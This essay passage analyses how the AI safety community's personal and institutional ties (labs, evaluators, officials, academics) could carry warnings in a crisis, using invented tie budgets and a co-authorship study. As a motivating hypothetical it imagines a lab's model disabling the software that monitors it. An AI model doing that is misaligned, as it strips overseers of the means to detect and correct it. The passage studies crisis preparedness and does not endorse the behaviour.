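Because ties need upkeep, people have to choose among them. Suppose someone can spend 100 hours a year on contacts outside their team. A strong tie takes 50 hours a year, about an hour a week, and a weak tie takes two hours, perhaps a coffee and a few messages. They can maintain two strong ties, fifty weak ties, or one strong tie and twenty-five weak ones.

To compare these plans, suppose also that every contact, strong or weak, has a 3% chance of hearing early about the next crisis and passing on the news. A strong tie has an 80% chance of providing costly help, such as a week of unpaid work, and a weak tie has a 1% chance. All these figures are invented, and the calculation treats the contacts as independent of one another:

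| Plan | Chance of an early warning | Chance of costly help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 strong ties | 6% | 96% |
| 50 weak ties | 78% | 39% |
| 1 strong tie and 25 weak ties | 55% | 84% |

For the mixed plan, the chance of a warning is 1 − 0.97²⁶ ≈ 55%, and the chance of help that demands a lot from the helper is 1 − 0.2 × 0.99²⁵ ≈ 84%. Compared with fifty acquaintances, the mixed plan is less likely to bring a warning but more than twice as likely to bring such help. Compared with two strong ties, its chance of help is 12 percentage points lower and its chance of a warning is 49 points higher. It would do worse if a crisis demanded several helpers at once, or if most of the acquaintances belonged to the same circle and heard the same news.

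The time needed to maintain a strong tie also depends on whether friends know one another. A weekly one-hour lunch with four teammates takes about 50 hours a year, or 12.5 hours per tie. Four close friends in four separate organisations would take 200 hours, because each has to be met separately. This may be one reason why people's close ties are concentrated in their own group even when they understand the value of outside ones. Organisers can save time by holding a small regular meeting of people from several organisations, which can maintain many ties at once, although those people will gradually come to hear the same things.

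### Calling someone after years of silence

A tie that nobody has kept up can still be useful, although the budget assumes it is worthless. Daniel Levin, Jorge Walter and Keith Murnighan tested this assumption in *Dormant Ties* (2011), which studied former working relationships and friendships that had lapsed but could be revived. They asked executives who were studying part-time for a business degree to get back in touch with such people and consult them about an important work project. The help the executives received compared well with the help they got from current contacts.

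Former strong ties were especially useful. They provided new information efficiently, as weak ties often do, but also had the trust and shared outlook that people usually find only among close contacts. This is probably because two former colleagues meet different people and learn different things after they part, while each still remembers whether the other was honest and competent. They resemble the trusted acquaintances that Levin and Cross found so valuable.

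Smith and his colleagues described a vice president at a technology company who lost his job and, as Kellogg Insight reports, began his search "with a colleague he had not spoken to in eight years". He then made three new contacts a day. A Detroit car worker who had also lost his job turned to his parents, friends and pastor. Many people could evidently get in touch with someone they have lost contact with but don't consider it, because such people do not readily come to mind.

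The study of executives is a limited guide to emergencies. The participants could choose whom to contact, and probably avoided anyone who had left on bad terms. They asked for advice, which takes the adviser an hour or so, and they were not under great time pressure. Nobody knows how many lapsed friends would give up a week of work or risk their job for someone they had not heard from in years.

Even a low chance of such help makes a difference to the budget. Suppose that the person with the mixed plan has ten former close colleagues and spends four hours a year checking where each now works and how to reach them. Those four hours mean giving up two acquaintances, which leaves one strong tie and 23 weak ones. If each former colleague has a 10% chance of providing costly help when asked, the chance that somebody will help rises from 84% to

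1 − 0.2 × 0.99²³ × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 94%

The chance of an early warning falls from 55% to 52%, assuming the former colleagues never call first. Even if each former colleague has only a 3% chance of helping, the chance of getting help that demands a lot of the helper is still about 88%. Keeping all ten relationships strong would have taken 500 hours a year.

Dormant ties take little time to revive only because people spent time building them earlier. Two colleagues who worked side by side for three years built up their trust during working hours, and nobody could build ten relationships like that by spending 100 hours on it in the year before a crisis. People who have changed jobs several times probably have many dormant ties. Young people in their first job have few, as do new organisations whose staff have never worked anywhere else.

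Reviving dormant ties also takes time, which is short in a crisis. If each call takes an hour, including catching up, reaching all ten people takes more than a working day. With only three hours, the person can make three calls, and the chance of getting help that is hard to give is back to about 88%. For a decision due within the hour, someone who already knows the situation is far more useful.

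Phone records do not show how many silent ties could be revived. Navarro and colleagues could see that neither person in a decayed tie had called, but not whether either would have answered. People can find out by calling a few former colleagues in a quiet month, which takes little effort and makes the next call easier. It is better to learn then, rather than during a crisis, that a number is out of date or that an old friend's new employer does not allow staff to discuss their work.

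## The AI safety community's ties and what it could build

Employers' confidentiality rules are a serious obstacle in AI, because a few competing companies hold much of the information people would need in a crisis. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, engineers and policy specialists who try to prevent advanced AI from causing severe harm. Some work in those companies, and others in evaluation organisations, universities, charities and governments.

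Suppose engineers at one laboratory find that their newest model has been switching off the software that monitors it. Other laboratories may have trained their models in similar ways, so their staff need to hear about it quickly and in enough detail to check their own systems. Outside evaluators can confirm the finding, and others may find them more credible than the laboratory. Officials may have to decide within days whether to intervene, and few could judge the evidence alone. Academics can help them and may be freer to speak than laboratory staff. Journalists matter most if the laboratory tries to keep the finding quiet or if the public has to do something.

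An official who needs an hour of technical explanation can probably get it from an academic acquaintance. Warning a rival laboratory may mean revealing trade secrets, which requires a closer tie. A joint pause would probably require several ties between laboratories.

### Safety and ethics researchers at twelve conferences

The best available measurements cover only academic publishing. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers. The paper describes safety research as mainly about keeping capable systems under control and avoiding catastrophe, and ethics research as mainly about fairness, accountability and harms that AI already causes. Some critics of safety research think it diverts money and attention from people AI is harming now, while some critics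 of ethics research think its recommendations are too vague for engineers to use.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else. They needed this step because, in a test, keywords alone had a false-positive rate of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

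They gave each paper a score, the number of safety keywords it matched divided by the number of all keywords it matched. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. They classed a paper as safety if it scored 1, as ethics if it scored 0, and as mixed if it scored anything in between. They classed authors in the same way by combining the scores of all their papers. Their network of co-authors includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers:

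| Class | Papers | Authors with at least two papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2,874 (44.6%) | 1,233 (27.0%) |
| Ethics | 2,959 (45.9%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |
| Mixed | 609 (9.5%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

About half of these authors are mixed, so they do not look much like two isolated camps. But one keyword from the other list is enough to make an author mixed, and the lists overlap. For example, the safety list includes "AI transparency" and the ethics list includes "transparency".

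The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. About 51% of collaborations would have been within one field if the 2,236 authors in the two unmixed classes had chosen co-authors from among themselves at random, so the divide is real, at least among these authors.

It is less clear what happened to the mixed authors in this calculation. A figure of 73.5% means that for every tie between the fields there are 0.735/0.265 ≈ 2.77 ties within safety. Likewise, 68.2% means that there are 0.682/0.318 ≈ 2.14 ties within ethics. The share of all ties within a field is then

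(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%

This matches the published figure exactly, so there was no third class. Roytburg and Miller must have either excluded the mixed authors or assigned each to one of the two fields. If they excluded the mixed authors, they removed the people most likely to connect safety and ethics, and 83.1% overstates the gap.

They also looked for brokers. The top 1% of authors by number of co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. To see whether this was unusual, Roytburg and Miller compared the network with two random versions. In one they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors, and in the other they rewired the ties but let everyone keep the same number of co-authors. They then removed the 100 best-connected authors from each:

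| Share of shortest paths between the fields | Actual network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 1%, after removing 100 authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

The 58.0% is only about five percentage points higher than it would be if the labels meant nothing. People with many co-authors are on the shortest paths between almost any two sets of researchers, so most of this concentration has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

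Roytburg and Miller call the connection between the fields extremely fragile because the top 1%'s share falls to zero once 100 authors are removed. But it also falls to zero in both random versions of the network, probably because those 100 include everyone in the top 1%. The top 5%'s share fell by less in the actual network than in either random version. Neither share measures how many researchers lose contact with the other field, which is what would matter in a crisis.

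The collaborations that remain after removing well-connected authors are better evidence that these authors connect the fields. Removing 100 of them raises the share of collaborations within a single field from 83.1% to 85.8%, and removing 400, fewer than 9% of all authors, raises it to 90.7%. The share of collaborations between fields therefore falls from about one in six to one in eleven.

The two fields are only moderately farther apart than chance would produce. A safety author and an ethics author were within five steps of each other in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The figure was 23.6% for two safety authors and 15.0% for two ethics authors, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a randomly chosen safety author than of a randomly chosen ethics author.

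Co-authorship also misses ties between friends, people who share an office and former colleagues if they haven't written a paper together, as may be true of old friends at rival laboratories. It can suggest ties that don't exist, since two people on a long list of authors may never have spoken. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured only active collaboration and left out preprints and companies' technical reports. Co-authorship also reveals little about the ties of officials and journalists, who seldom write conference papers. The study gives good reason to think that safety and ethics researchers don't work together much, but it can't show whether an engineer with an urgent warning would know whom to call.

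### A warning about cryptography

Some channels between laboratories and government exist. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

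The government went public first, on 2 December, and urged a faster move to newer cryptographic standards. The companies confirmed their part three days later. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that in those three days conflicting warnings unsettled the markets, and officials and the laboratories then coordinated their statements to calm people down.

It is encouraging that the two companies and the government could keep a dangerous secret and act on it together. Their secrecy probably contributed to the week of confusion, since people outside the group had a frightening announcement and very few facts. We can't infer much about personal relationships from the episode, because the companies have not published exact timelines or said when each learned of the other's findings and whether their researchers ever talked directly.

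Anthropic and OpenAI had worked together before the joint statement that Ma (2026) calls "rare" in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. In the summer of 2025 they tested the safety of each other's public models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). A year later both signed an open letter with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies. The signatories warned that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that they called for "collective action".

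All of these were fairly easy cases for cooperation. Weak cryptography threatened the companies' own systems, and neither company had done anything wrong by finding the flaw. A laboratory whose own model has been disabling its monitoring could lose customers to its rivals by telling anyone, so it may be much slower to call the government.

### Evaluators inside a laboratory

Outside evaluators might learn of such a problem even if the laboratory wanted to keep it quiet. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, an evaluation organisation, access similar to that of its own employees. The six-person team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

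By then, METR had nearly finished a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks examining performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

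Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind this estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

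METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. It had seen a private version of the company's August risk report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An arrangement like this lets an evaluator vouch for a conclusion without passing on the facts behind it. That may be enough for an official who has to decide whether to worry. It is much less useful to engineers at a rival laboratory, who need to know exactly what went wrong to look for it in their own models. A company also has the most reason to redact those technical details.

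METR has links to many of the organisations that would need to act. It says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on risk assessments. It belongs to a consortium at the US standards agency NIST, is a partner of the AI Security Institute, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise in early 2026 in which four of the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. But METR has to protect each company's secrets, so it could find the same fault at two companies and be unable to give either the details.

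Close contact also creates a risk of capture, in which people who are supposed to check an organisation begin to serve its interests. METR is funded by donations and says it discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot remove, but it depends on companies for access and free use of their models. If a company can cut off an evaluator's access, the evaluator has something to lose by criticising it bluntly, even if it takes no money from the company.

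Working with several companies reduces the danger. An evaluator with equally valuable access to five companies loses a fifth of that access when one ends the relationship, while an evaluator with a single partner loses all of it. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is some evidence that access has not silenced it. Still, readers cannot count the criticisms an evaluator dropped before publication.

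### What happens when safety staff leave

Some safety researchers have decided they can do more good outside the laboratories. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

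*Akash's Shortform*, an earlier forum post, urged people at laboratories to consider quitting for government and policy work, though it did not recommend that everyone leave. It argued that competitive pressure dominated decisions inside companies, while governments were still unsure what to do.

The number who leave makes a large difference to the ties between a laboratory and the outside world. Imagine a laboratory with 20 safety researchers who all know one another well. If *m* of them leave, each leaver has a tie to each of the 20 − *m* who stay, so *m*(20 − *m*) ties now cross the laboratory's boundary:

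| Researchers who leave | Ties between leavers and stayers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 19 |
| 5 | 75 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 15 | 75 |
| 20 | 0 |

The first few departures create many new ties. But if everyone who cares about safety follows Bengio's advice, they will have no close colleagues left inside who work on it. They might still know people in other departments, but those people would be less likely to see a dangerous test result or recognise its importance.

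This argument is only about ties, and there may be better reasons to leave or stay. The example makes leaving look more useful than it is. A researcher who resigned in protest may have offended former colleagues, and those who stayed may not be allowed to discuss their work. Leavers' knowledge of the laboratory's models goes out of date within months, and the friendships fade unless somebody keeps them up.

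### The antitrust suit

Conversations between current employees of different laboratories carry a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

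The suit's claims are unproven, and they concern public statements by executives. But if such statements can lead to a lawsuit, a company's lawyers will probably worry even more about private talks between its engineers and a competitor's. They may object less to a warning about a specific fault than to a discussion of whether both companies should pause, though that discussion might be more important in a crisis.

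Companies can probably lower this risk by reporting separately to the same government office, which doesn't require them to agree on anything with each other. The office then becomes the broker between them, so coordination depends heavily on whether its staff can understand both reports and notice that they describe the same problem.

### Proposals made before the crisis

People who expect a crunch time have mostly planned for it in ways other than building relationships. Eli Tyre's 2021 list of preparations leaves them out, although a reply suggested drills. Drills could show which contacts work. For example, an organiser could give one engineer a harmless fictional warning and record how long it takes to reach a named official, who passes it on and whether the technical details arrive intact. A drill would reveal much less about whether people would risk their jobs in a real crisis, because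 they would know it was a drill.

*How major governments can help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023) recommends that governments get to know leading AI researchers and organisations early, "so that future crises can be handled relatively smoothly". It also recommends that they keep their options open for future monitoring and regulation, and advises caution overall. These aims can conflict, because an official who has built a friendly relationship with a laboratory over several years will find it easier to get an honest answer at short notice, but may also find it harder to regulate the laboratory.

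Other proposals would make people less dependent on friendship. The policy ideas in *Radical Optionality* include legal protection for laboratory employees who report dangers to the appropriate government office, and secure channels through which governments can share information with close allies. A protected employee needs the office to take the report seriously, but doesn't need a friend there. Legal protection also makes reporting less risky, so more people should be willing to come forward, though it does little for someone who wants to warn a rival laboratory.

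METR wants to make inspection from inside more systematic. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it proposes analysing a developer's internal incidents and finding out whether its AI agents could cause serious harm undetected. Evaluators who did this regularly would also get to know the staff they have to question, and would have practice explaining alarming results to one another.

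Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that crises usually activate existing plans and seldom produce new ones. It recommends preparing treaties and agreements in advance. If this is right, contacts will be most useful when they already have a plan to activate. Without one, even an engineer and an official who trust each other can lose days working out who has the authority to act.

The fullest case for redundancy is in Maharaj (2025), *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, a short talk to AI safety researchers. Tegan Maharaj, who also works on climate and ecology, approaches risk as an ecologist. She assumes that some AI disasters will happen and asks how to limit them. She wants precautions that are "multiply redundant at multiple scales", from individuals and communities to organisations, regions and countries. Her list includes warning systems, drills, quarantine protocols,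 more diverse decision-makers and human back channels, so that there is always a working human backup.

She argues that off switches will not work without such backups, because turning off an AI system that everyone depends on would be too expensive. The same reasoning applies to communication. If the AI system that handles a laboratory's messages is the suspected problem, the laboratory's staff need the phone numbers of people who can act on a call.

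Maharaj also says that the safety community almost wants a fragmented ecosystem. This makes sense as a way to protect against a single failure or a shared mistake, since groups that think differently are unlikely to overlook the same thing. But it can leave groups unable to act together, as Granovetter thought had happened in Boston's West End. Redundant groups still need some ties so that a warning from one can reach the others.

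### Three programmes

These proposals leave open how the community should divide its time among different kinds of tie. It could put that time into a small circle of people who trust one another, many acquaintances, or a few strong ties across each boundary.

To compare the three programmes, imagine six organisations: three rival laboratories, an evaluator, a government office and a university. They form 15 pairs. In the first programme, one person from each organisation joins a circle that meets for an hour every week. In the second, five acquaintanceships link each pair. In the third, two close friendships link each pair. Nobody in the second or third programme has more than one tie outside their own organisation.

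Suppose, as in the earlier time budget, that a separate friendship takes 50 hours a year from each person and an acquaintanceship takes two. Each person has an independent 20% chance of being unreachable on the first day of a crisis. To compare secrecy, suppose that a participant at one laboratory has to get a secret to all five other organisations. That participant may first have to tell colleagues who have the necessary outside ties. Each colleague or close friend who hears the secret has a 2% chance of leaking it, and each acquaintance has a 10% chance. All these figures are invented:

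| | Small circle | Wide acquaintance | Strong ties across each boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with outside ties | 6 | 150 | 60 |
| Ties between organisations | 15 strong | 75 weak | 30 strong |
| Hours a year, for everyone together | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Chance that two given organisations have no direct link | 36% | 0.6% | 13% |
| Chance that the secret leaks | 10% | 46% | 17% |

The example leaves out journalists because people don't trust them with information that has to stay secret. It also counts a link as useful whenever both people can be reached, which makes ties to acquaintances look more useful than they are.

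#### A small trusted circle

The case for the circle is that in some crises very few people can safely be told. If a laboratory discovers an easy way to break into banks, telling 150 people could be worse than telling none. Six people who have met every week for years can share the facts the same morning, and each knows how much to rely on the others' judgement. They can also bargain, since someone who gives way today can expect a favour in return. The cryptography case partly supports keeping the first discussions small, although the public accounts describe companies and a government, not a circle of friends.

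The circle takes little effort to maintain because one meeting keeps up all 15 ties. But it includes only one person from each organisation, and if that person is ill, leaves or has to obey an order from a company lawyer, the organisation loses its link to the others. A standing private meeting of people from three competing laboratories could also look like collusion, whatever they discuss.

Six people are relatively easy to capture, because a laboratory that wins over the evaluator and the official has won over everyone in the circle who is supposed to check it. Members may also hold back criticism because they value their place in the group. Since they hear the same arguments every week, they could all become confident in the same mistake, which is the kind of groupthink Maharaj fears. People outside the circle did not choose its members and may not follow their advice.

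#### Wide acquaintance

Acquaintances are more useful than a small trusted circle when nobody can predict where a crisis will begin or who will be able to stop it. The first person to notice a fault could be a junior engineer, a graduate student or an official in a small country, none of whom would be likely to belong to a circle of six. With 75 ties among the six organisations, there is almost always somebody to call. Acquaintances can also include ethics researchers and journalists, whom a trusted circle of safety specialists might never think to invite.

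This programme takes the same 300 hours as the circle, but only two hours a year from each participant. It also survives departures well, because a person who changes jobs removes only one of five ties between two organisations. No company could easily capture 150 people, though a company that hosts most of the conferences where they meet would have some influence over who gets to know whom.

But most of these people would do little more than listen and pass the message on. An acquaintance at a rival laboratory has no strong reason to believe an alarming claim from a competitor, and the engineer has no strong reason to trust the acquaintance with the evidence. In the example, a secret that must reach all five organisations leaks almost half the time. The 75 ties would also bring less variety if they all came from the same few conferences.

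#### A few strong ties across each boundary

Strong ties across boundaries are most valuable when organisations that distrust each other have to cooperate, which is the situation Krackhardt and Stern had in mind. An engineer can tell one friend at a rival laboratory about a fault without telling a whole group, and the friend can ask awkward questions that an official statement would not answer. If two friendships cross each boundary, one can serve as a backup for the other, and people can compare what they heard. An evaluator with close contacts at several laboratories may also notice when one contact describes a problem differently from the rest.

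This programme takes ten times as many hours as either of the others, because each pair of friends has to meet separately. The 3,000 hours a year would also only maintain existing friendships, and creating them would take several years and far more than 30 introductions. Organisers could save much of this time by starting with former colleagues who now work in different organisations, or by covering only the most important boundaries between organisations. Covering five of the 15 pairs of organisations would take 1,000 hours a year, but organisers would have to decide beforehand which organisations will need each other.

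Friendship can bias people's judgement. An evaluator may go easy on a laboratory if a close friend there would lose their job over a critical report, and an official may believe a friend's reassurance without asking for evidence. Friendships are also harder for outsiders to see than formal partnerships. Organisations could require staff to disclose these ties and not let them lead assessments of laboratories where they have close friends. The two friends could still call each other in an emergency.
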